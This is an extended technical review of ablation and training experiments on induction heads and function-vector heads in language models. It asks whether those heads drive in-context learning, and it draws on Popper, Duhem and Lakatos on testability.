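Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed groups of heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix-matching score and mean-ablated the top 1% and 3%, about 10 and 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

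Their main tasks used meaningless labels, so a model had to learn the labels from the prompt. In the repetition task, four letters such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and four random letters have the label "Bar". In one of the word tasks, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". No example shared a word with the item to classify, so matching identical words couldn't give the answer. The four-way version adds two more labels. Accuracy, in percent, was:

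| Model and task | Full model | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, words, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, four-way words, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2, repetition, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2, words, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
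| InternLM2, four-way words, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 31.6 points, on Llama's repetition task. With its examples, the full model scores 41.3 points above the 50% expected from guessing, and about ten heads account for roughly three quarters of that gain. Ten random heads account for 13%. Llama therefore passes the test for a majority on this task. InternLM2 doesn't, since removing even 3% of its heads eliminates only about 40% of its gain on repetition and 14% on the two-way word task. Induction heads clearly matter more than random ones in both models, but how much more varies greatly with the model and the task.

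Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring how much better the models did with ten examples than with none. On a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama's heads cut this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, the ablated model did worse with examples than without. On hate speech detection, however, removing Llama's induction heads reduced the benefit no more than removing random ones.

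They also left the heads in place but blocked each token from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. On the abstract tasks, this generally hurt performance about as much as removing the heads, and often more in InternLM2. They conclude that the heads depend on this induction pattern. The result links the damage to where the heads attend, but the blocked positions include the labels of the earlier examples, which a head might use for something other than copying. A blocked head also has to attend somewhere else, so it may output misleading information, which could explain why blocking sometimes did more harm than removal.

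Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they identified the heads only by behaviour and that a "true induction head must be verified mechanistically". They also left out the copying score. They point out that ablating one part of a model can't show that it is the only part that matters.

Bansal and colleagues, whom later papers often cite alongside this study, estimated how much each of OPT-66B's 4,608 heads contributed to 14 tasks and removed the least important first, rather than removing induction heads as a group. Average accuracy barely changed until they had removed about 70% of the heads. The important heads tended to have higher prefix-matching scores, which they take as support for Olsson and colleagues. But the model's total prefix-matching score fell steeply once they had removed more than 40% of the heads, well before accuracy did. The accuracy and prefix-matching results use slightly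 different rankings of the heads, but they suggest the model could lose a good deal of its prefix matching and still do these tasks.

### Function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, which encode the task in a prompt. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They scored induction heads by attention on repeated random tokens. To score a head as an FV head, they used a method from Todd and colleagues:

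1. Give the model correct prompts for a task, such as naming opposites, and average the head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer illustrates the task.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for a new item.
4. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output replaced by the average from step 1, and record the probability again.

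FV score = P(correct answer, output replaced) − P(correct answer, output unchanged)

If the probability of "late" as the opposite of "early" rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many tasks, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

They also tested whether the heads' output is enough to make a model do a task. They added up the average outputs of the top 2% of FV heads and inserted the sum into the model a third of the way through its layers. In most of the models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers.

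Induction heads and FV heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the others, 5–15% of the top induction heads were also top FV heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, that would be one to three heads out of 20. The smallest models provide little evidence about overlap, because the top 2% of Pythia 70M's 48 heads is a single head.

Yet the induction and FV scores are correlated. In most of the models, the top FV heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked equally high for FV. An experiment that removes many induction heads will therefore remove some FV heads too.

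### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt removed the 1–20% of heads with the highest induction or FV scores and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they had not used to find the FV heads. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. As they removed more heads, the two sets overlapped more and the effects of removing them became more similar.

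They then repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion, skipping any head in the top 2% for FV when they removed induction heads, and any head in the top 2% for induction when they removed FV heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects. Zero ablation, and replacing a head's output with that of another head, gave similar results to mean ablation.

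The token-loss difference gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed it more than removing FV heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind changed it no more than removing random heads did.

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies credited induction heads with in-context learning. They think the most important is that Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference, which doesn't track few-shot accuracy well. Earlier ablations also did not allow for the correlation between the two scores, and some of the studies used small models, in which induction heads matter more.

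These reasons explain Olsson and colleagues' results better than those of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Only the correlation between induction and FV scores could explain Crosbie and Shutova's result, and it would have to be unusually strong. They greatly reduced accuracy by removing just 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads, and in Yin and Steinhardt's models few or none of the very top induction heads were also top FV heads. Nobody in either study measured FV scores in Llama-3-8B, so the overlap may be different in that model.

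The two studies' results may also differ because their tasks differ. With labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", the right answer is always in the prompt, and a head that attends to the right example can copy it. In many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Induction heads should matter more when a model can copy the answer, and the ablations of token and concept heads in Llama-2 are consistent with this. If so, the two studies don't conflict, and "few-shot accuracy" is too broad a measure to determine whether models need induction heads.

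### What exclusion leaves out

Sparing the FV heads might remove a confound, but it might also exclude the induction heads that matter. The overlap figures help to decide between these possibilities. In the seven models with no overlap, the top 2% of induction heads contain no FV heads, so exclusion spares none of the strongest induction heads. It changes the result only when researchers remove more than that 2% and reach FV heads further down the induction ranking. In the other five models, exclusion does spare a few of the strongest induction heads.

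The heads that exclusion spares may hardly be induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more, so a head at the 95th percentile would score below this common cut-off. If Yin and Steinhardt's models are similar, exclusion mostly removes a confound from tests of the claim about literal induction.

Yin and Steinhardt's experiment can count against the claim that literal induction drives few-shot learning, but it can't test a broader claim in which inferring a task also counts as induction. Yang and colleagues' symbolic induction heads are essentially FV heads. Anyone who counts those as induction heads can reply that, by excluding FV heads, Yin and Steinhardt left the most important induction heads intact and then reported that the rest did little.

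Heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector (FV) heads are a problem under either definition, because removing a whole head can't show which of its functions the model was using. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the effect of removing induction heads to these shared heads, and suspect that their FV-like behaviour is responsible. An experiment could instead block only the shared heads' attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, and check whether few-shot accuracy falls.

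The selection method also favours FV heads. A head gets a high FV score by improving the model's answers on few-shot tasks, so removing such heads can be expected to harm few-shot accuracy. Induction heads are scored by their attention to random tokens, whether or not this attention affects any prediction. Using different tasks for scoring and testing prevents the heads from being tailored to particular tasks, but doesn't correct this imbalance. A fairer comparison would also select induction heads by their causal effect, for example on copying, and then test both groups on a third kind of task.

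### Two conjectures about how the heads are related

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures to explain why induction and FV scores are correlated. The first is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and strong FV heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual FV heads began with high induction scores, which then fell as their FV scores rose, and no head changed in the other direction. On this view, the induction heads that remain in a finished model contribute little, at least to few-shot tasks. The conjecture doesn't explain the FV heads that never had high induction scores.

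The second conjecture is that FV heads combine induction with some other mechanism. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention is spread over several functions, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt think this is harder to reconcile with their ablations, since removing FV heads without notable induction scores still seriously impaired in-context learning.

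That objection is weaker than it looks, because exclusion skips only the top 2% of induction heads. Typical FV heads are at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so most of the supposedly pure ones still rank well above average. The objection holds if heads at that level do almost no induction. But if they do a meaningful amount, FV heads may still rely on induction, and sparing them also spares part of the mechanism being tested.

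### Models that reuse their layers

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues repeated the exclusion experiment on models built in unusual ways. They compared three models of about 3 billion parameters, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second began with four layers and repeatedly duplicated its middle four until it had 36, and each copy then trained separately. The third ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass, so it had only 28 distinct layers.

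In all three models, removing FV heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, still sparing the top 2% of FV heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Sparing FV heads therefore doesn't guarantee that induction heads will look unimportant. The results also imply that a model's need for induction heads depends on its architecture and training. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences could be chance.

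The few-shot tests may understate the role of induction heads, because Kapl and colleagues replaced the heads' output only at the end of the prompt and while the model wrote its answer. An induction head that helped the model process the examples earlier in the prompt would have kept working there. FV heads should matter most at the end of the prompt, since FV scores are also measured there. In the token-loss tests, Kapl and colleagues replaced the output at every position.

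They also plotted the damage at each position in a text, after removing 9% of the heads. Past the first few tokens, removing FV heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount. Removing induction heads did more damage as the context grew. In the grown and looped models it eventually did more than removing FV heads, but in the ordinary model FV heads remained more important throughout. This changes how to read the token-loss difference, as these invented losses show:

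| | 50th token | 500th token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.40 |
| FV heads removed | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 2.95 | 2.70 | 0.25 |

Only removing the induction heads changes how much prediction improves between the two positions, but the model without FV heads predicts worse at both positions than the model without induction heads. Induction heads can therefore matter most for the improvement even though FV heads matter more for predicting the later token.

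### Comparing heads with MLPs

Models may need other parts besides attention heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the output of the strongest induction head in each of eight small models and measured how well the models could still complete repeated sequences. The damage was significantly greater than for 24 random heads in three of the models, and weak in the GPT-2 family. Removing the whole MLP in the same layer did about as much harm as removing the head, or more. In Pythia 70M, performance fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

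An MLP is much larger than one attention head, and removing it may disrupt everything the model does, so the comparison doesn't show that MLPs do the copying. Removing a single head also doesn't measure the effect of redundant ones. Still, the task was literal copying, where induction heads should have their greatest advantage. Removing MLPs also did more damage in OPT-66B. Bansal and colleagues could remove most of its attention heads with little effect, but few-shot accuracy fell sharply once they had removed more than about 10% of the MLPs.

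An ablation can show that a model loses most of its in-context learning without induction heads, but this doesn't mean that the heads carry out most of it. If removing the induction heads destroys 75% of an ability and removing an MLP also destroys 75%, the two can't each account for three quarters of it. The losses add up to more than 100% because the model needs both components at once.

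## Whether in-context learning needs induction heads to develop

A trained model may no longer need its induction heads for in-context learning but still have needed them to develop it, just as a stone arch needs a wooden frame only while it is being built. If so, ablating the heads in the finished model might do little harm, even though they drove in-context learning in an important sense.

Olsson and colleagues also used "drive" in this way. They thought it natural to suppose that induction heads carry out in-context learning and that "their formation is what drives all the other changes observed". Yin and Steinhardt's results on the Pythia models fit this reading. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before strong FV heads appeared, and some heads changed from induction heads into FV heads. FV heads could therefore matter more than induction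 heads in a finished model and still have needed them to develop.

### Why timing and ablation cannot settle it

The timing fits equally well with the rival explanation that the model learns to combine heads in different layers, and that this separately produces induction heads and other means of in-context learning.

Ablation shows what a model uses at one moment in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models with roughly 1 billion parameters each and found that the heads performing induction change during training. Most of the final induction heads appear early, along with other strong induction heads that later stop showing the induction pattern. Ablating the induction heads of a finished model therefore misses some of the heads that performed induction when in-context learning first appeared. Ablating heads at an early checkpoint would include them, but it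 wouldn't show whether the model needed them to learn something else later.

A direct test requires preventing induction heads from forming, continuing the training, and seeing what the model learns. Singh and colleagues developed a way to intervene throughout training by holding chosen activations fixed, but they applied it to synthetic data. Induction is surprisingly hard to suppress in a model trained on ordinary text.

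### Training a model not to copy

Şahin and colleagues describe several failed attempts to suppress induction heads in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They first penalised prefix matching on random tokens, but the model still copied in natural text. When they applied the penalty to the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell, but the model learned to attend one position away from the usual target and could still repeat random sequences. They also reset the weights of every head that scored above 0.3, and a 160-million-parameter model then formed three times as many induction heads as usual.

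These failures are informative in themselves, since they show that a model can copy without the attention pattern that the standard test looks for. The researchers therefore stopped trying to control the heads and removed the incentive to copy. Their method, HAPAX, takes its name from *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It leaves a token out of the training loss if the token completes a pair that has already occurred in the same context:

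leave out position j if (x(i − 1), x(i)) = (x(j − 1), x(j)) for some earlier position i

For example, in "the red fox chased the red dog", with one token per word, the rule treats the last three tokens as follows:

| Token | Pair it completes | Did the pair occur before? | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | chased the | No | Yes |
| red | the red | Yes | No |
| dog | red dog | No | Yes |

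The model still receives every token, but the loss leaves out its prediction of the second "red". Literal induction would also predict "fox" after the second "red", and the loss still penalizes that mistake. At every position the loss includes, induction would copy the wrong token, so HAPAX trains the model not to copy.

The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. The rule excluded 13.2 billion of them, nearly a third. By the end, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly reached prefix-matching scores above 80% early in training. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 80%, and it formed gradually over 1,800 steps.

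Training on fewer tokens does not explain the difference. A control run excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

### What the model learned anyway

The researchers then gave both models 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of picking it out of the new item. Each prompt contained five examples. With few possible answers, the right one often appears among the examples by chance, so the researchers also ran a version that excluded any example with the same answer as the new item. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

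| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Plurals, tenses, synonyms, opposites (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering whole texts (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
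| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

On the usual prompts, the HAPAX model did better on 13 of the 22 tasks that showed a significant difference. With the answer excluded, it did better on 26 of 28. Performance on most tasks also improved when prompts had five examples instead of one, so the models were learning from their prompts and not just recalling facts.

The timing is even harder to reconcile with the developmental claim. On prompts with the answer excluded, both models began to improve at similar points in training. In two more pairs of runs, both kinds of model stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then rose together. The ordinary models had gone through their jump in token-loss difference by step 1,600, so induction came first in those models. But the HAPAX models improved on the same schedule without the jump.

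The count of 26 out of 28 probably overstates how well the HAPAX model learns tasks. Its training taught it to avoid any token that had already followed the current one, which helps when the answer is excluded from the prompt's examples. Suppose the task is to label a text positive or negative. If the answer is "positive", all five examples are labeled "negative", so a model that avoids repeating labels could be right without reading the text. On this task, a HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 86.7% with the answer excluded but only 28.8% on the usual prompts. The usual prompts have the opposite bias because they favor a model that copies a common label.

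Plurals, tenses and translation are better evidence because they have many possible answers, and scores hardly change when the right answer is left out of the examples. Eight of these tasks showed a significant difference, and the HAPAX model did better on all eight, although its translation was poor in absolute terms. Some of this lead may also come from making fewer copying mistakes. But the HAPAX model should have done much worse if in-context learning needed induction heads to develop.

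The HAPAX model did much worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks, where the answer is part of the new item. When the task was to give the first of three listed words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. For finding a person's name in a text, the figures were 72.0% and 19.9%. Among the extractive tasks where the two models differed significantly, the HAPAX model did worse on all but one.

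Literal induction can't do these tasks by itself. If the prompt ends "foil car purple:", the answer "foil" has not followed a colon before. Learning to copy repeated pairs may therefore help a model learn to copy in more flexible ways. Or the HAPAX model may just have learned to avoid repeating words. In either case, the developmental claim is better supported for tasks that require copying than for other tasks.

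### What the token-loss difference was measuring

HAPAX seems to prevent in-context learning altogether on the 2022 paper's measure. In one of the further runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 nats and then stayed at about 0.42. The HAPAX model's difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, which means later tokens were harder to predict than earlier ones.

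A negative value is partly a by-product of the method. Tokens later in a text are more likely to complete a repeated pair, and HAPAX makes a model bad at predicting those tokens. The researchers therefore recalculated the measure on texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and its results did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model's.

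The jump in in-context learning that coincides with the formation of induction heads seems to consist mostly of better copying. Induction heads copy by definition, so we would expect copying to improve when they form. This considerably weakens the argument from co-occurrence. On text that copying can't predict, in-context learning improves more gradually, and the improvement is the same in a model with few induction heads.

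### The induction heads that remained

HAPAX reduced induction but did not eliminate it, so a defender of the developmental claim can reply that a few weak induction heads are enough for in-context learning to start developing.

The surviving heads are weak candidates for induction heads. Six of the ten strongest prefix matchers suppress copying, compared with two in the ordinary model, so the 2022 definition excludes those six. Some of the matching may not come from training. The researchers took the output of an early layer with a previous-token head from the partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into an untrained model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among those that became strong prefix matchers in the trained model. Random starting weights can thus give some heads a slight tendency to match.

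The HAPAX model could still repeat some random sequences, so some of its parts must have been copying. The reply is therefore possible, but anyone who makes it has to explain why the loss of most induction heads did not delay abstractive learning. Someone who says a single head is enough would also need to predict what happens when that head is lost too.

The stricter variant comes closer to this test. It also excludes tokens similar to ones the model could copy, and its accuracy on random sequences was 89% below the ordinary model's. Its average accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% on the usual prompts. With the answer excluded, it averaged 12.8%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model, but it did better on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a significant difference.

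The stricter rule also removes much useful training, and the researchers ran no random control for it, so the lower averages may not mean that less induction leads to less in-context learning. Translation provides evidence against that link, since accuracy rose from 4.3% in the ordinary model to 6.1% with HAPAX and 7.9% with the stricter rule. The stricter model also named 29.1% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, although it could barely copy.

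The conclusion depends on how broadly induction is defined. FV heads developed under HAPAX, and so did the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues regard as a type of induction head. If these count as induction heads, one could argue that HAPAX left the important ones in place. The experiment tests whether abstractive learning needs *literal* induction to develop, and it is the best evidence so far on that question.

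### Learning a task where copying is useless

The developmental claim might be true in a weaker form if models reuse part of the induction circuit for other kinds of in-context learning. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention model with a small classifier on top to test how a model learns to infer a task. Each of three tasks assigned its own labels to the same 64 classes of item. The model saw four items labeled according to one task and had to label a fifth. None of the four belonged to the same class as the fifth, so the model could not look up its label in the examples.

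The model learned in three stages:

1. It ignored the examples and guessed from the new item alone, with 30–40% accuracy.
2. It began to use the labels in the examples, without checking which item each belonged to, and reached about 75%.
3. Its first layer joined each item to its label and its second layer read the joined pairs, which brought accuracy to 100%.

The second stage works by elimination. In a simplified version with two tasks and a different label for every class, a new item has two possible labels. If one of these appears in the examples, it belongs to another item, so the answer must be the other label. With K classes and four examples, one of the two appears with probability 4/(K − 1), which gives:

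accuracy = 0.5 + 2/(K − 1)

For eight classes, the predicted accuracy is 79%, and the trained models came very close to the predictions. A model can therefore gain much from its context without matching anything, and the HAPAX model may have used a similar method when the right answer was missing from its examples.

In the third stage, the first layer does what a previous-token head does in the induction circuit. Minegishi and colleagues take this to mean that even a simple copying task helps a model learn to infer tasks. That is plausible for a language model, which learns both to copy and to infer tasks. But their model developed this first-layer behavior without any task that rewarded copying, so the behavior doesn't have to come from induction. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the formation of an induction head did drive the toy model's learning, but the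 answer to its task was always in the prompt.

The separate stages were much less visible when the model had two heads per layer. One head went through the stages while the other settled on the simplest solution, and overall accuracy rose smoothly. A new circuit could therefore have formed abruptly under HAPAX even though there was no sudden jump. The HAPAX result shows only that in-context learning can develop without the particular jump reported in 2022.

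### Making induction heads form earlier or later

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports the main evidence for the claim that in-context learning needs induction heads to develop. The researchers estimated how much each training sample contributed to induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models with the most influential samples, up to 10% of the total, either removed or repeated. Removing these samples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. In-context learning changed in the same direction as the heads, which the paper calls direct causal evidence for a link between the two.

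However, the intervention changes the training data, so it may affect more than the induction heads. Many of the influential samples are highly repetitive, such as XML code and strings of repeated characters. Without them, a model gets less practice with repetition in general, which could affect in-context learning by other routes. Another problem is that any measure that includes repeated text will change when copying does. HAPAX avoids this problem by testing abstractive tasks separately. The heads also eventually reached similar scores whether the samples were removed or repeated, so the experiment tests when in-context learning develops more than whether it can develop without induction heads.

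Suppressing induction heads almost completely seems possible. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter language model with less weight on the tokens that encourage induction, and almost no induction heads formed. Giving these tokens more weight made the heads form sooner and score higher. Wang and Murfet wanted to control the circuit, not to test few-shot learning. Using the same method on a model large enough for few-shot tasks would help answer the objection that HAPAX left a few induction heads behind.

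Batch size offers another way to shift the heads. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that the number of training updates before they form depends on the number of texts per update, B, and the length of each text in tokens, C, but not noticeably on the size of the model:

updates = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

With texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 1,300 for a batch of 128. The larger batch therefore needs fewer updates but more text, about 170 million tokens instead of 46 million. If few-shot learning needs induction heads, it should never appear before them, whatever the batch size. The paper leaves open whether earlier heads lead to different in-context learning. It also reports that no induction heads form with texts of 16 tokens or fewer, but this is a weak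 test because the model is never trained on texts long enough to hold many examples.

The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) have a built-in copying mechanism. They form 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet they copy better. HAPAX reduced both induction heads and copying, so comparing few-shot learning in the two kinds of model could show whether the heads or practice at copying matters more.

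### Giving a model extra practice at copying

*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tests whether more practice at induction improves in-context learning. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on natural text mixed with short copying exercises, a method they call Bi-Induct. Each exercise was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. One variant reversed the second copy, and another mixed the two directions. The chance of inserting an exercise before a natural text was 50% at the start of training and fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size used the same compute, so the exercises replaced some natural text.

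At the two smaller model sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and produced them in earlier layers. Few-shot performance did not consistently improve. On standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct variant scored 22.5 against 22.7 for training on natural text alone at the smallest size, 23.9 against 23.6 at the middle size, and 24.3 against 24.2 at the largest. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing from a list, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone.

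The researchers then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, with a minimum of one, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads. Each cell shows the percentage change in accuracy on the simpler tasks, first without the induction heads and then without the random ones:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
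| With forward copies | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With reversed copies | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Removing induction heads harmed the models trained only on natural text most. Sabry and Belz conclude that extra training on induction makes it more visible without making the model depend on it more, perhaps because several heads learn to do the same thing.

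The figures for the largest model allow a simpler explanation. The version trained with forward copies may have lost less because it had fewer induction heads. Each layer has 24 heads, so the top 2% is a single head, and the researchers removed one from each of the 30 layers. Of these 30 heads, 12 had a positive copying score in the model trained on natural text, but only 6 did in the one trained with forward copies. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a gain of 17%, which also suggests that these comparisons are noisy.

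Bi-Induct is weak evidence against the developmental claim, because a model may need some induction heads without benefiting from more. All the models formed some, and among the versions of the largest model, the one with more induction heads performed best on the simpler tasks. The copying exercises also made the models worse at predicting natural text, which could have cancelled out any benefit from extra heads. Since the researchers examined the heads only at the end of training, the experiment can't show whether in-context learning began earlier in the models trained on these exercises.

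## What could count against the claim

Most experiments so far test literal induction. When one goes against the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning, a defender can reply that the heads that matter do a fuzzier or more abstract kind of induction. Philosophers of science have long debated when such a reply is legitimate, and their work helps separate the versions of the claim that an experiment could refute from those that would fit any result.

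### Prohibited results and rescued theories

In *Science*, a lecture on how to tell science from pseudoscience, Popper (1957) argued that a good theory rules out certain events. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place. Astronomers could check this during an eclipse, and the theory would have been wrong if they had found no shift.

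Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that the first man needed to prove he dared commit a crime, and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Since the theory fits both cases, neither is evidence for it.

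A theory can also start out testable and become untestable. In Popper's view, some of Marx's predictions about the coming revolution were testable and turned out false, and his followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper called such a rescue a "conventionalist twist". He thought it was always possible but lowered the theory's scientific status. The literal version of the induction claim could become untestable in the same way if its defenders widened the meaning of "induction" after each failed test.

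The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that no experiment in physics tests a hypothesis by itself, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. According to Duhem, this showed that something in Newton's system was wrong, but not which part. Physicists could have kept the particles and changed their assumptions about how water acts on them.

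Duhem thought that the logic was simpler in physiology. If a physiologist cuts a certain root of a spinal nerve, part of the body should lose movement but keep its sensation, and anyone can see whether it does. Ablating an attention head looks like the same kind of experiment, but interpreting the result takes more assumptions. If a model still learns from its context without its induction heads, the hypothesis may be false, or one of these may be true:

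- The test for induction heads missed some of them.
- Other heads took over their work.
- The tasks do not represent in-context learning in general.

Duhem let a physiologist blame an unexpected twitch on some other cause only if a separate experiment had given evidence of that cause. The same rule is reasonable here, so someone who says that other heads took over should show that they did. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that scientists can always save a hypothesis by adjusting something else.

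The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that scientists often have good reason to keep a theory after a failed prediction. If the Earth moves around the sun, nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory, but astronomers were right to accept the theory before then.

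Lakatos therefore assessed a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. A programme has a hard core of ideas that researchers refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they change when a prediction fails. It is progressive if each change leads to new predictions and some of these come true, and otherwise it is degenerating. For induction heads, the hard core would be the claim that induction drives in-context learning, and the protective belt would include the definition of induction and the choice of measure. On this view, researchers may widen the definition as long as the wider version predicts something new.

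### Stretching a concept

Lakatos also studied how the meaning of a term changes during an argument. One of his examples is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, or polyhedra:

corners − edges + faces = 2

For an ordinary cube, corners minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it, the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. This refutes the formula, which gives 2 for every polyhedron, only if the hollow cube is a polyhedron. Lakatos, in *Proofs and Refutations*, called this "refutation by concept-stretching". In a passage from the book's dialogue, reproduced in the online thread *LAKATOS discussion*, a character named Pi says that such solids became counterexamples only when mathematicians stretched the original meaning of "polyhedron".

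Widening the meaning of "induction head" makes the claim harder to refute, because the work of more heads then counts in its favour. Widening the meaning of "polyhedron" has the opposite effect on Euler's formula, which becomes easier to refute because it has to fit more solids.

Suppose removing a model's literal induction heads reduces its in-context learning by 10%. Removing the fuzzy ones as well brings the reduction to 35%, and removing the task-level ones too brings it to 90%. For the same model, the statement "induction heads perform most in-context learning" is then false under the first two definitions of "induction head" and true under the third.

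A broader definition of "in-context learning" makes the claim harder to defend, because induction heads would then have to drive more kinds of behavior. The claim is therefore easiest to defend with a broad definition of "induction head" and a narrow definition of "in-context learning", such as better prediction of repeated text.

### The charge, premise by premise

The charge that the claim has become untestable can be set out as an argument:

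1. A testable claim must rule out some result.
2. Literal, fuzzy and task-level behaviour all count as induction.
3. Any head that matters for in-context learning shows at least one of these behaviours.
4. So no ablation can count against the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning.

A testable claim must rule out some result, as Popper argued. This principle still holds after the objections of Duhem and Lakatos if the claim can rule out results in combination with auxiliary assumptions that researchers can check separately. "Induction heads perform most in-context learning" rules out nothing until someone specifies which heads count, how to remove them and how to measure how much in-context learning is lost.

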